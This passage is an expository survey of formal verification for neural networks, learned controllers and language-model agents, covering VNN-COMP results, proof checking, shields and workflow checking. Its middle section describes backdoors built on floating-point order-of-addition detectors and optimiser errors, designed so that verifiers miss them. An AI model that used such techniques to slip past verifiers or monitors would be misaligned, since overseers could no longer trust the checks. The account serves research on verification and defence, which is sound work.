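Together the cases give 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, which proves both specifications. The split works only because the verifier keeps the formulas. With intervals alone, the first case would still give −1 to 2, because intervals do not record that a cancels.

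### Branch and bound

For large networks, the verifier repeats the same two steps in a method called branch and bound. It computes bounds for the whole region and, if they are too weak, splits the problem in two, either on the state of an undecided unit or by cutting the input box, and computes bounds for each part. It closes a part once the bounds prove the property there, and stops if it finds a real counterexample. With k undecided units there may be 2ᵏ cases, so the method is practical only when good bounds close most branches early.

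No known method avoids this growth in general, because the problem is NP-complete. SAT ReLU, a set of test problems designed by Edoardo Manino, illustrates why. It turns random logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Each network's output can reach 1 on permitted inputs exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula, and computer scientists have spent decades looking for such an algorithm.

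*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, first made the field widely known. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, fixes these violations as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. In practice it can often leave many units unsplit.

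Katz and colleagues tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each of four kinds of turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could analyse. Some queries took days, and some never finished.

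### What current verifiers can do

Since 2020 researchers have compared their tools every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

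The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 per cent. The table shows some of its results, including three from a second track for problems that fewer teams chose to attempt.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence and its rephrasings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
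| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in specified flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft-part lifetime (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | Stable, monotonic or in-range estimates | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Limited violation of physical and operating constraints | 63 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 175 of 200 |
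| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 125 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness, some with only a few pixels changed | 18 of 18 |

The 95 per cent figure needs careful reading because it counts counterexamples as well as proofs. On one set of 180 image problems, α,β-CROWN solved 153, but only 22 of these were proofs. The figure also depends on which problems are included. Two fifths of the main-track problems come from the tiny sentence classifiers, and the people who propose problems choose or adapt them with verifiers in mind. For instance, one object-detection problem uses a much smaller network in place of most of the original. Some selection makes the problems harder, since the vision-transformer set leaves out most images for which a simple method finds a proof or a counterexample.

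The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is almost two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem and fewer than two thirds of the vision transformer problems. If only one pixel can change, most units in even a huge network stay either on or off. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the exact ReLU encoding does not cover them.

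The 2026 competition grew to 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition introduced a richer specification language for stating conditions about several networks or about two runs of the same one, such as monotonicity, which compares the outputs for two inputs. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second.

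Verifiers are programs and have bugs of their own. In 2025 the competition included 50 problems called SoundnessBench, each with a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is almost certainly wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and a tool called CORA reported 18. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs, and counterexamples contradicted 19 of them. (NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.)

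One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Kaulen and colleagues want the competition to require this eventually. The size of the proofs is an obstacle, because a proof by branch and bound has to justify every branch. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) removed unnecessary steps from such proofs. Their best algorithm made the proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification itself took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

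### Why not prove that a network recognises pedestrians?

A carmaker would like to prove that whenever a pedestrian is in view, the network reports one. A standard query for this property requires a definition of the region D of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that definition as conditions on pixel values, since the value of a single pixel tells us almost nothing about what is in the picture. That is why engineers train a network for the task. In ACAS Xu, by contrast, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "straight ahead and approaching" is easy to write as a box.

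Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from one image. The vision-transformer queries use small colour images with 3,072 pixel values and allow each value to change by 1/255, a single brightness step. If every value can go up, go down or stay the same, the box of allowed images contains about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵ digital images. They look identical to a person, but there are too many to test individually. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, the new image is normally outside the box.

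A network can be provably robust and still wrong, because robustness is defined relative to the class the network itself gives x*. A network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a lamp post can provably make the same mistake throughout the box around x*, and a network that always outputs "lamp post" is robust everywhere. A robustness result is therefore most useful when a person has also checked the label of x*. Proving robustness over a larger box would establish more, but larger boxes leave more units undecided and make the bounds looser, and a large enough box contains images that should get a different label.

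Researchers have tried to define regions by something more meaningful than pixel values. In the MetaRoom problems, a verifier checks whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach connects the network to a generator, a second network that produces images. In one set of problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The region is a box with only five dimensions, and a verifier can check whether the network's distance estimate is about right throughout it. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle in fog, the verified model doesn't include fog, and the proof doesn't cover how the network behaves in it.

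### How far is this from language models?

VGG16 is the largest of the networks whose sizes Ladner and colleagues list, with 138 million parameters. Large language models have billions, and some have a trillion or more. Their architecture widens the gap, because VGG16, though difficult to verify, is mostly piecewise linear, while a language model is a transformer. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions in the input), and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with something easier to verify. A language model also produces text one piece at a time and reads each piece back in, so a property of a whole answer involves hundreds of passes through the network.

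safeNLP is the competition's closest benchmark to language. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The proposers generated rephrasings of a sentence, converted them too, and drew the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier must determine whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in 647.

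The proof starts only after the conversion, so it neither assumes nor guarantees anything about the language model. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The proofs establish that a classifier with 128 hidden units behaves consistently on certain boxes of numbers. This could still be useful, since a small verified classifier can screen the inputs of a larger system, but the proofs don't show whether each box captures the meaning of a sentence.

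### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Another line of work tries to prove a network's average accuracy using an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. A formula gives the right answer for this task, and running the network on every input would prove its exact accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with K, so this method is infeasible for long inputs.

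Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, offers a shortcut. Suppose researchers believe that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. They can use the weights to check how much more attention the network pays to larger numbers and how reliably it copies, and then prove a lower bound on accuracy that covers many inputs at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme as a program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed bound. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it is then weak or takes a lot of computation.

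Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. The bound can therefore be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* describes this as the method's main value and lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

This approach is still at an early stage as a way to certify networks. The 2024 transformers had a single attention layer and none of the other main components of a language model, and Gross and colleagues could not shorten one major part of the proof very much. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. Most of this noise probably cancels out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which it all adds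 up, so the bound gets weaker with each step of the computation. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be proofs in the same sense.

### The network that runs is a different function

All of these methods treat the weights and outputs as real numbers. A computer stores a floating-point number as a significand with a fixed number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The result of 2⁵³ + 1 falls between them, and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of a sum therefore matters:

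- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

A network computes thousands of sums. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. Parallel hardware may also change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network f(x; θ) from the deployed network r(x; θ, E), where E is everything in the environment that affects the arithmetic. If the environment is random, r is a set of possible outputs. In the terms used so far, f is the verified model, r belongs to the realised system, and the difference between them is a model gap.

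Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that this kind of error can lead a verifier to certify a network as robust around an image even though the running network misclassifies a nearby one. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precisions. Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked the verifier's own arithmetic. They built a network with a hidden backdoor that caused numerical errors in the optimisation software some verifiers rely on, so those verifiers missed the backdoor. The attack did not work on verifiers that used only careful bound propagation.

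Careful bound propagation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the real-number result. Szász and colleagues proved that the interval may still miss the output of the running network. Take the sum

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, with 512 ones.

Suppose a network sums 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. Adding them in that order causes no rounding, so a verifier that uses this order gets an interval containing only 512. But if the deployed network starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones, each 1 is rounded away, and the final result is 0. This lies outside the verifier's interval, even though the verifier made no arithmetic error and its conclusion is correct for real numbers.

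They turned sums like this into detectors and built them into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network behaves normally until a detector finds that it is running with a certain precision or order of addition, then changes its answers. One version, running in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when it received them ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when it received them one at a time.

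Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks, including versions of β-CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Among the backdoors that depend on order, all ten detected the easiest, six missed the second, and all ten missed the hardest, which uses the sum above. None of the eight environments they tried triggered that last backdoor, so it is more a demonstration that the guarantee can fail than a practical attack. The other backdoors worked in at least one environment.

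Someone has to plant a backdoor like this, so the results matter most when a network comes from a supplier the user doesn't trust. In ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. But Kaulen and colleagues report counterexamples from the 2025 competition that violated the specification on one machine and not on another. The scoring on SoundnessBench depended on how the organisers handled this. NeuralSAT and CORA gained points for their wrong proofs when only exact violations were accepted, but lost points for them when an error of 10⁻⁶ was allowed.

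### Repairs

The most direct solution is to keep the computing environment fixed and verify the network in that environment. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed output if the running network always uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition, and the verifier follows them exactly. But the guarantee ends when somebody updates a library, changes the processor or sends the inputs in larger batches. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a firm limit on the rounding error.

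If the order of addition can vary, the verifier has to cover every order. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always produce the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A cruder method widens each interval by a standard worst-case error estimate that holds for any order. For n numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, the estimate is roughly (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For the sum with 512 ones it is about 1,026, so the interval becomes 512 ± 1,026, which contains 0 and would expose the backdoor. With ordinary weights the estimate is far smaller, but it accumulates from layer to layer and makes true properties harder to prove.

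The VNN-COMP organisers changed their rules in 2026. They now run each counterexample on a fixed version of one software library, and the input must lie exactly in the specified region. If the output breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds and a borderline case may give a different result elsewhere. A checkable proof of the kind Isac and colleagues work on doesn't settle such cases either if its steps use exact real-number arithmetic, because every step can be correct and the deployed network can still give a different answer.

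## What can be proved about a learned controller in the physical world?

A proof about a network covers a single pass from input to output. A network that steers a car does this many times a second, and each command changes what the sensors measure next. Steering errors that seem harmless individually can add up to a crash. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with the machine it controls, such as a car or an aircraft, which engineers call the plant.

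Write xₖ for the state at step k, which for a car might be its position, speed and heading. If u is the function the network computes and f stands for the equations of motion, then

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, u(xₖ)).

A learned controller and the physical system it controls form a transition system with infinitely many states, so no tool can check the states one by one. A proof has to cover every trajectory from a whole set of starting states, such as all positions within 10 centimetres of the middle of a lane. Engineers can include measurements and deadlines in the specification by writing it in signal temporal logic, one of the languages surveyed in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025). In this logic, G[0,7] (d ≥ 0.3) means that the distance d stays at 0.3 metres or more for the first seven seconds.

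### Following all trajectories at once

Reachability analysis starts with the set X₀ of starting states, computes a set X₁ that contains every state the system can reach in one step, then computes X₂ from X₁, and so on up to a time limit. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe up to that limit. Computing the exact sets is intractable for nonlinear systems, so tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. An overlap with the unsafe region may therefore be a false alarm.

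The overestimate of where the system can be tends to grow with each step. Suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane, with x between −1 and 1, and at each step the network moves it back by half of x. The true offset halves each time. But a tool that tracks only ranges, and not how the correction depends on x, subtracts a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from one between −1 and 1 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range extends about 58 metres to each side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the middle.

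*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) avoids this loss by putting the network and the equations of motion into one mixed-integer optimisation problem, with straight-line bounds around the nonlinear parts. The optimiser finds the lowest and highest value of each state variable after one step. These ranges form a box, which doesn't record how the variables relate to each other. Suppose the set of states starts as a square and each step rotates it by 45 degrees, as can happen with a pendulum's position and speed in suitable units. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it should be. A wider box also loosens the next set of bounds on the network.

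A tool can instead treat several steps as a single problem, which *Polyhedral Enclosures* calls symbolic analysis. This keeps the relations between variables, but ten steps need ten copies of the network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) limits the computation by describing some undecided ReLU units exactly and relaxing the rest. Another method represents the set by polynomials plus an interval for the accumulated error. When the interval gets too wide, the tool absorbs it into a new set of polynomials, which loses some accuracy immediately but slows the later growth of the error. According to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), absorbing the interval adds large errors when there are many state variables. Engineers can also cut the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately, if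 they have enough computing time.

### A proof without a time limit

Reachability proofs usually cover a few seconds of operation. But Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise control system has to be safe however long the trip is. They start instead with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are acceptable in each state. They prove that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever, and then check that the network obeys it.

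Differential dynamic logic can describe both the decisions of a controller and continuous motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a car at position p on a line, which must keep p > 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. The safety claim is

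(T > 0 and p > 0) implies [(choose v with p + Tv > 0; drive for at most T seconds)*] p > 0.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program". The proof is by induction. If p is positive at the start of a cycle, then after t seconds the car is at p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the car's position is still positive when the next cycle begins.

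To extend this proof to a network, the engineer has to show that for every p > 0 the network's output v satisfies p + Tv > 0. This condition concerns only a single pass through the network. Suppose the network computes v = −p. Then p + Tv = p(1 − T), which is positive exactly when T < 1. The car therefore stays safe indefinitely if the controller runs every half second, but if it runs every two seconds, a car at 3 metres drives backwards at 3 metres per second and ends up at −3 metres.

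Real vehicles need more complicated envelopes. A car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that encloses the curved conditions between straight lines, passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier, and checks possible counterexamples against the exact formula.

They applied it to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, for a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. Each network has 270 ReLU units and handles a different previous instruction to the pilot. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. For an intruding aircraft in level flight, the tool proved the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six networks left the envelope, and the number of input regions where this happened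 ranged from 5,259 to 49,428 per network. In one case, the network advises a pilot who is already climbing to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advice. They also do not extend to intruders that are climbing or descending, for which Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks.

### Shields

Engineers who cannot verify a network may still be able to use it with a shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces unsafe ones. A tool can build a shield from a finite model by first marking every state that breaks the specification. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield allows only actions that are certain to avoid the marked states. The tool does not need the network's weights or any information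 about its training.

A shield does need a model of the surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls this the method's main downside and argues that it is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. The car on the line shows what can happen when the model is wrong. Suppose the shield's model sets the time between decisions at T = 0.5 seconds. At p = 2 the shield allows v = −3, because 2 − 1.5 is positive. If a busy processor delays the next decision to a full second, the car reaches −1, even though the shield calculated correctly.

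Shields can also work with probabilities, but someone must supply them in a Markov decision process, a transition system that gives the probability of each outcome of an action. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the shield calculates the best achievable chance of avoiding a violation over the next k steps after each possible action. It does this during operation and only for states that could arise soon, so it doesn't have to compute every case in advance.

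### A highway simulator that contradicts its specification

Prebet and colleagues used an envelope, a network verifier and two kinds of shield on a 2025 challenge problem about highway driving. The organisers provided a written specification and a simulator. The team proved that, in a single lane, a car that always keeps enough room to stop never hits the car in front, even when that car brakes as hard as possible.

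The simulator did not match the specification, in which braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by one step. A car moving at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. The proof therefore did not apply to the networks that came with the challenge, and the team trained a new one whose actions set the acceleration directly.

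The verifier found 14,917 regions in which the new network left the envelope. Leaving the envelope does not always cause a crash, so the team ran simulations from these regions and observed 538 crashes, or 3,593 if the car in front made an emergency stop. The network also crashed in 996 of 1,000 starting situations in which the car in front braked hard but a crash was avoidable. There were no crashes with either shield. During training, cars in front had rarely braked hard, and the simulator had always given the network's own car full braking power, which the specification does not guarantee.

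A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The verifier still found 11,059 regions outside the envelope, and simulations from these produced thousands of crashes. In 221 simulations the car crashed even when it braked, which the proof rules out. These crashes came from the simulator, which moves cars in small time steps, and they disappeared when the steps were shorter. Neither the specification nor the simulator had been compared with a real road. Prebet and colleagues took the specification as correct throughout, but they acknowledge that a simulator can sometimes be the better description.

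### The racing car and the missing rays

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, did make that comparison, with a small autonomous racing car in a hallway with right-angled turns. The car measures distances with LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and times their reflections. A network with two hidden layers takes 21 of these distances and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle is constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

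The verified property was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway, never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to take the first turn and reach about the middle of the next stretch. The model had equations for the car's position, speed and heading, and a formula for each ray's reading. If the nearest point of a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves at angle a from that direction, the reading is d / cos a.

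This formula made verification difficult. For a wall one metre away, turning a ray from 75 to 77 degrees lengthens the reading by nearly 60 centimetres, so a small uncertainty about the heading causes a large uncertainty about the input. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the tool must follow both possibilities. The team had to divide the range of starting positions into pieces of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres. For the first controller in the study, verifying each of 100 pieces took over an hour on average. Only about a tenth of the total verification time was spent on the networks, and the rest on the car and its sensor. The tool could handle only about 40 of the full sensor's 1,081 rays.

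Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve 21-ray controllers with two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and the tool verified seven of them. The tool ran out of time or crashed on the other five, which does not mean they were unsafe. Each controller then drove the real car ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

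| Training | Result of verification | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Verified | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | Not verified | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Verified | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | Not verified | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered because of how the LiDAR handles reflections. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface and does not return, the sensor registers nothing in that direction. The verified model calculates every reading from the car's position and the walls, so it does not account for missing rays. When the team removed five rays near the turn in simulation, that controller was safe in only 24 per cent of runs, while two of the TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 per cent.

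Ivanov and colleagues say that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the unverified controllers did about as well, with 45 safe runs out of 50 against 64 out of 70 for the verified ones. With the surfaces uncovered, the training algorithm mattered far more than the verification result. An earlier warning sign was that both verified DDPG controllers had needed the smaller pieces, which suggests they were sensitive to small changes in their input.

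Adding the fault to the model would not have made the proof succeed. If any five of the 21 rays can fail, each reading has 20,349 possible patterns of failure, and the simulated crashes suggest that the property is false in such a model anyway. The team tried and failed to train a controller that could cope with missing rays. Researchers still use the problem as a test case, and *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) evaluates a runtime monitor on one of the DDPG controllers with three or five rays missing.

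### Why perception is the hardest part to model

The racing car's sensor had a formula that was right most of the time, but nobody has a comparable formula for a camera in city traffic. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that for traditional targets such as device drivers, engineers can usually model the environment as free to do anything within a few constraints. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model that lets pedestrians and other drivers do anything produces too many false alarms to be useful, because almost no moving car can be sure of avoiding a pedestrian who may appear anywhere. A narrower model needs assumptions about how people behave, which engineers would have to learn from limited data.

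The task of a perception network also resists definition. "How do you specify 'a car'?" asks Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. The proposed answer is to specify the whole vehicle instead, with a formula such as

G (dist(vehicle, object) > Δ),

which says that the vehicle always stays more than a distance Δ from any object. This formula says nothing about pixels or labels. It also separates mistakes that matter from mistakes that don't. In tests of an automatic braking system, Seshia shows one misclassified image that is of no concern and another that is a real hazard.

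This makes the specification much easier to write, but the environment model is still hard to write. Proving the distance formula requires a description of the images the camera might produce when an object is 20 metres ahead, which is the same set of images that nobody can describe for a pedestrian detector. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) includes a racing-car controller that can safely drive any sequence of track segments, because it ends each one facing straight ahead, ready for the next. This holds only if the controller always has the car's exact position.

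### Probabilities learned from data

Engineers can model only how often the detector is right and leave out the images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins, counts how often the detector finds the obstacle in each bin, and gives the results to a probabilistic model checker.

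Suppose a car passes through three bins, takes one picture in each, and crashes only if it misses the obstacle every time. The detector found the obstacle in 90 of 100 test pictures from each bin. Using 0.1 as the chance of a miss gives a crash probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But 100 pictures are a small sample, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a miss runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The upper end gives a crash probability of about 1 in 180. The simple estimate would meet a requirement of at most 1 crash in 500, but this more cautious one would not.

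Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities and the model checker finds the worst combination. To be 95 per cent sure that all the intervals are right at once, they need higher confidence in each, which makes the intervals wider. They widen the intervals again because the detector may perform better at one end of a bin than at the other. Narrow bins reduce this second correction but leave fewer pictures in each. In a test with a synthetic detector, their range contained the true safety rate for every bin width they tried. Without the second correction, it did so only when the bins were very narrow.

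The size of that correction comes from a curve fitted to the data, and the guarantee assumes that the curve does not understate how much the detector varies within a bin. The three-picture calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If fog causes them, a detector that misses once may miss every time, and the chance of a crash could be close to 1 in 10.

A car may also meet conditions, such as fog, unlike those in which engineers collected the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee in two parts. The first is a probability of safe behaviour, provided that the true probabilities lie inside the model's intervals. The second is the confidence that they do. The team collects fresh data from a new environment and calculates the probability that the old intervals still fit. If the model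 gives a 99 per cent chance of safety but has only a 60 per cent chance of fitting the new environment, the overall guarantee is the product of the two, about 59 per cent.

They calculate this fit separately for each state of the model. Their theorem covers the cautious choice of using the worst state's figure. But some states have so little data that this figure is nearly always very low, so in practice they use the median. The median can stay high when the model is wrong in almost half of the states, and those could include the last few metres before the obstacle.

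## Can the behaviour of a language-model agent be certified?

An agent that handles refunds looks up orders and sends payments. Software can record these actions exactly, so a proof about them doesn't have to describe camera images or braking distances. The difficulty is the language model that chooses the actions. Researchers verified software agents long before language models became common, but those agents stored their reasons for acting in a form that a verification tool could read.

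### Agents with a list of beliefs

A belief-desire-intention program contains a list of what the agent currently believes, a list of its goals, and plans written by an engineer. One plan for the refund agent might be: if the goal is to settle a claim and the beliefs include "customer identified", send the refund. In the 2010s Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verified programs of this kind for vehicle convoys, unmanned aircraft and satellites. Their specifications combine temporal logic with operators for what an agent believes, wants and does. In this style, the shop could require

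G (refund implies B_agent identified),

which means that whenever the agent pays a refund, it believes that the customer is identified. To evaluate the belief operator B, the tool looks for "identified" in the agent's list. An agent can believe something false, whereas the knowledge operator K applies only to facts.

The model checker runs the actual agent program, so nobody has to build a separate model of it. Each time the program reads its sensors or messages, the checker tries every combination of facts that could arrive. Five yes-or-no facts give 32 combinations per reading. A successful check therefore covers every set of beliefs the agent could form from those facts, including mistaken ones.

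Such a check proves that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, which is weaker than proving that the outcome is safe. To show that no stranger ever receives a refund, the shop would also need G (B_agent identified implies identified), meaning that whenever the agent believes a customer has been identified, the customer really has been. A single forged passport would make that false. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately. Nobody can model everything around an aircraft accurately, but the program that makes its decisions can be inspected, so they proved what they could about the program and left the sensors to other methods.

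A language model has no such list of beliefs, and no written plans to inspect. An engineer can ask it what it believes, but the answer is more generated text. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes agents that work out what to do while running, using tools and acting in surroundings that nobody fully modelled in advance.

### Letting the language model do anything

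The usual solution is to assume nothing about the language model. The verified model allows it to propose any action at any time, with any details. The verified model's paths therefore include everything the real language model might do, so by the simulation argument, a property that holds on all those paths also holds for the real system. The proof doesn't require access to the weights, and it still holds if the language model is upgraded or a customer persuades the agent to propose a foolish action.

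On its own, such a model breaks the refund rule immediately, because it allows the language model to pay a stranger. The restriction has to come from the ordinary program that reads the language model's output and carries out its requests. If that program blocks payment until the customer database shows a completed check, it guarantees (not refund) W checked whatever the language model outputs.

This approach suits safety properties better than liveness properties. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) cites Schneider's result that a monitor which watches a program and halts it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't make the language model close a request, since the model may keep asking for one more document.

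The surrounding program can at least make sure that the work stops. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for agents that work in several steps, each with a limited number of attempts. A failure in a later step can send the agent back to an earlier one and restore the attempts already used. If each step had its own allowance of such repairs, two steps could keep restarting each other forever. With a single allowance of R repairs for the whole job, the total number of attempts is at most (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' limits. For example, a job with three steps, four attempts per step and two repairs can take at most (2 + 1) × 12 = 36 attempts. The customer may still not get a refund, but the agent can't keep running up costs indefinitely.

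### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many agents work within a workflow that engineers designed in advance. One step might classify an email, another draft a reply and a third send it, with the language model choosing between branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts such a workflow from code written with any of four popular agent frameworks and turns it into a graph.

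Agentproof checks whether a payment can happen without human approval by deleting every human step from the graph and searching from the start. If the search still reaches the payment tool, some route avoids approval. For rules about the order of actions, Agentproof combines the graph with a small automaton, much as a model checker does. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

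Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects, such as a step with no exit, in five workflows and a missing human approval step in ten. The test shows that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are in practice.

Here too, the labels can be wrong. In LangGraph workflows, the tool treats any step with "human" in its name as a human step, so it would count a language-model step called "humanise_reply" as one. The rules can also be wrong. The rule named "Deploy approval" is "deploy → F approve", which requires approval after the software goes live. The rule "(not deploy) W approve", which has the same form as the refund rule, would require approval beforehand.

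A graph of an agent's possible tool calls helps only if it rules out some sequences. If the language model may call any tool at any time, the graph connects every tool to every other, and almost any rule about the order of calls fails. Such agents have to be checked while they run.

### Checking each action as it comes

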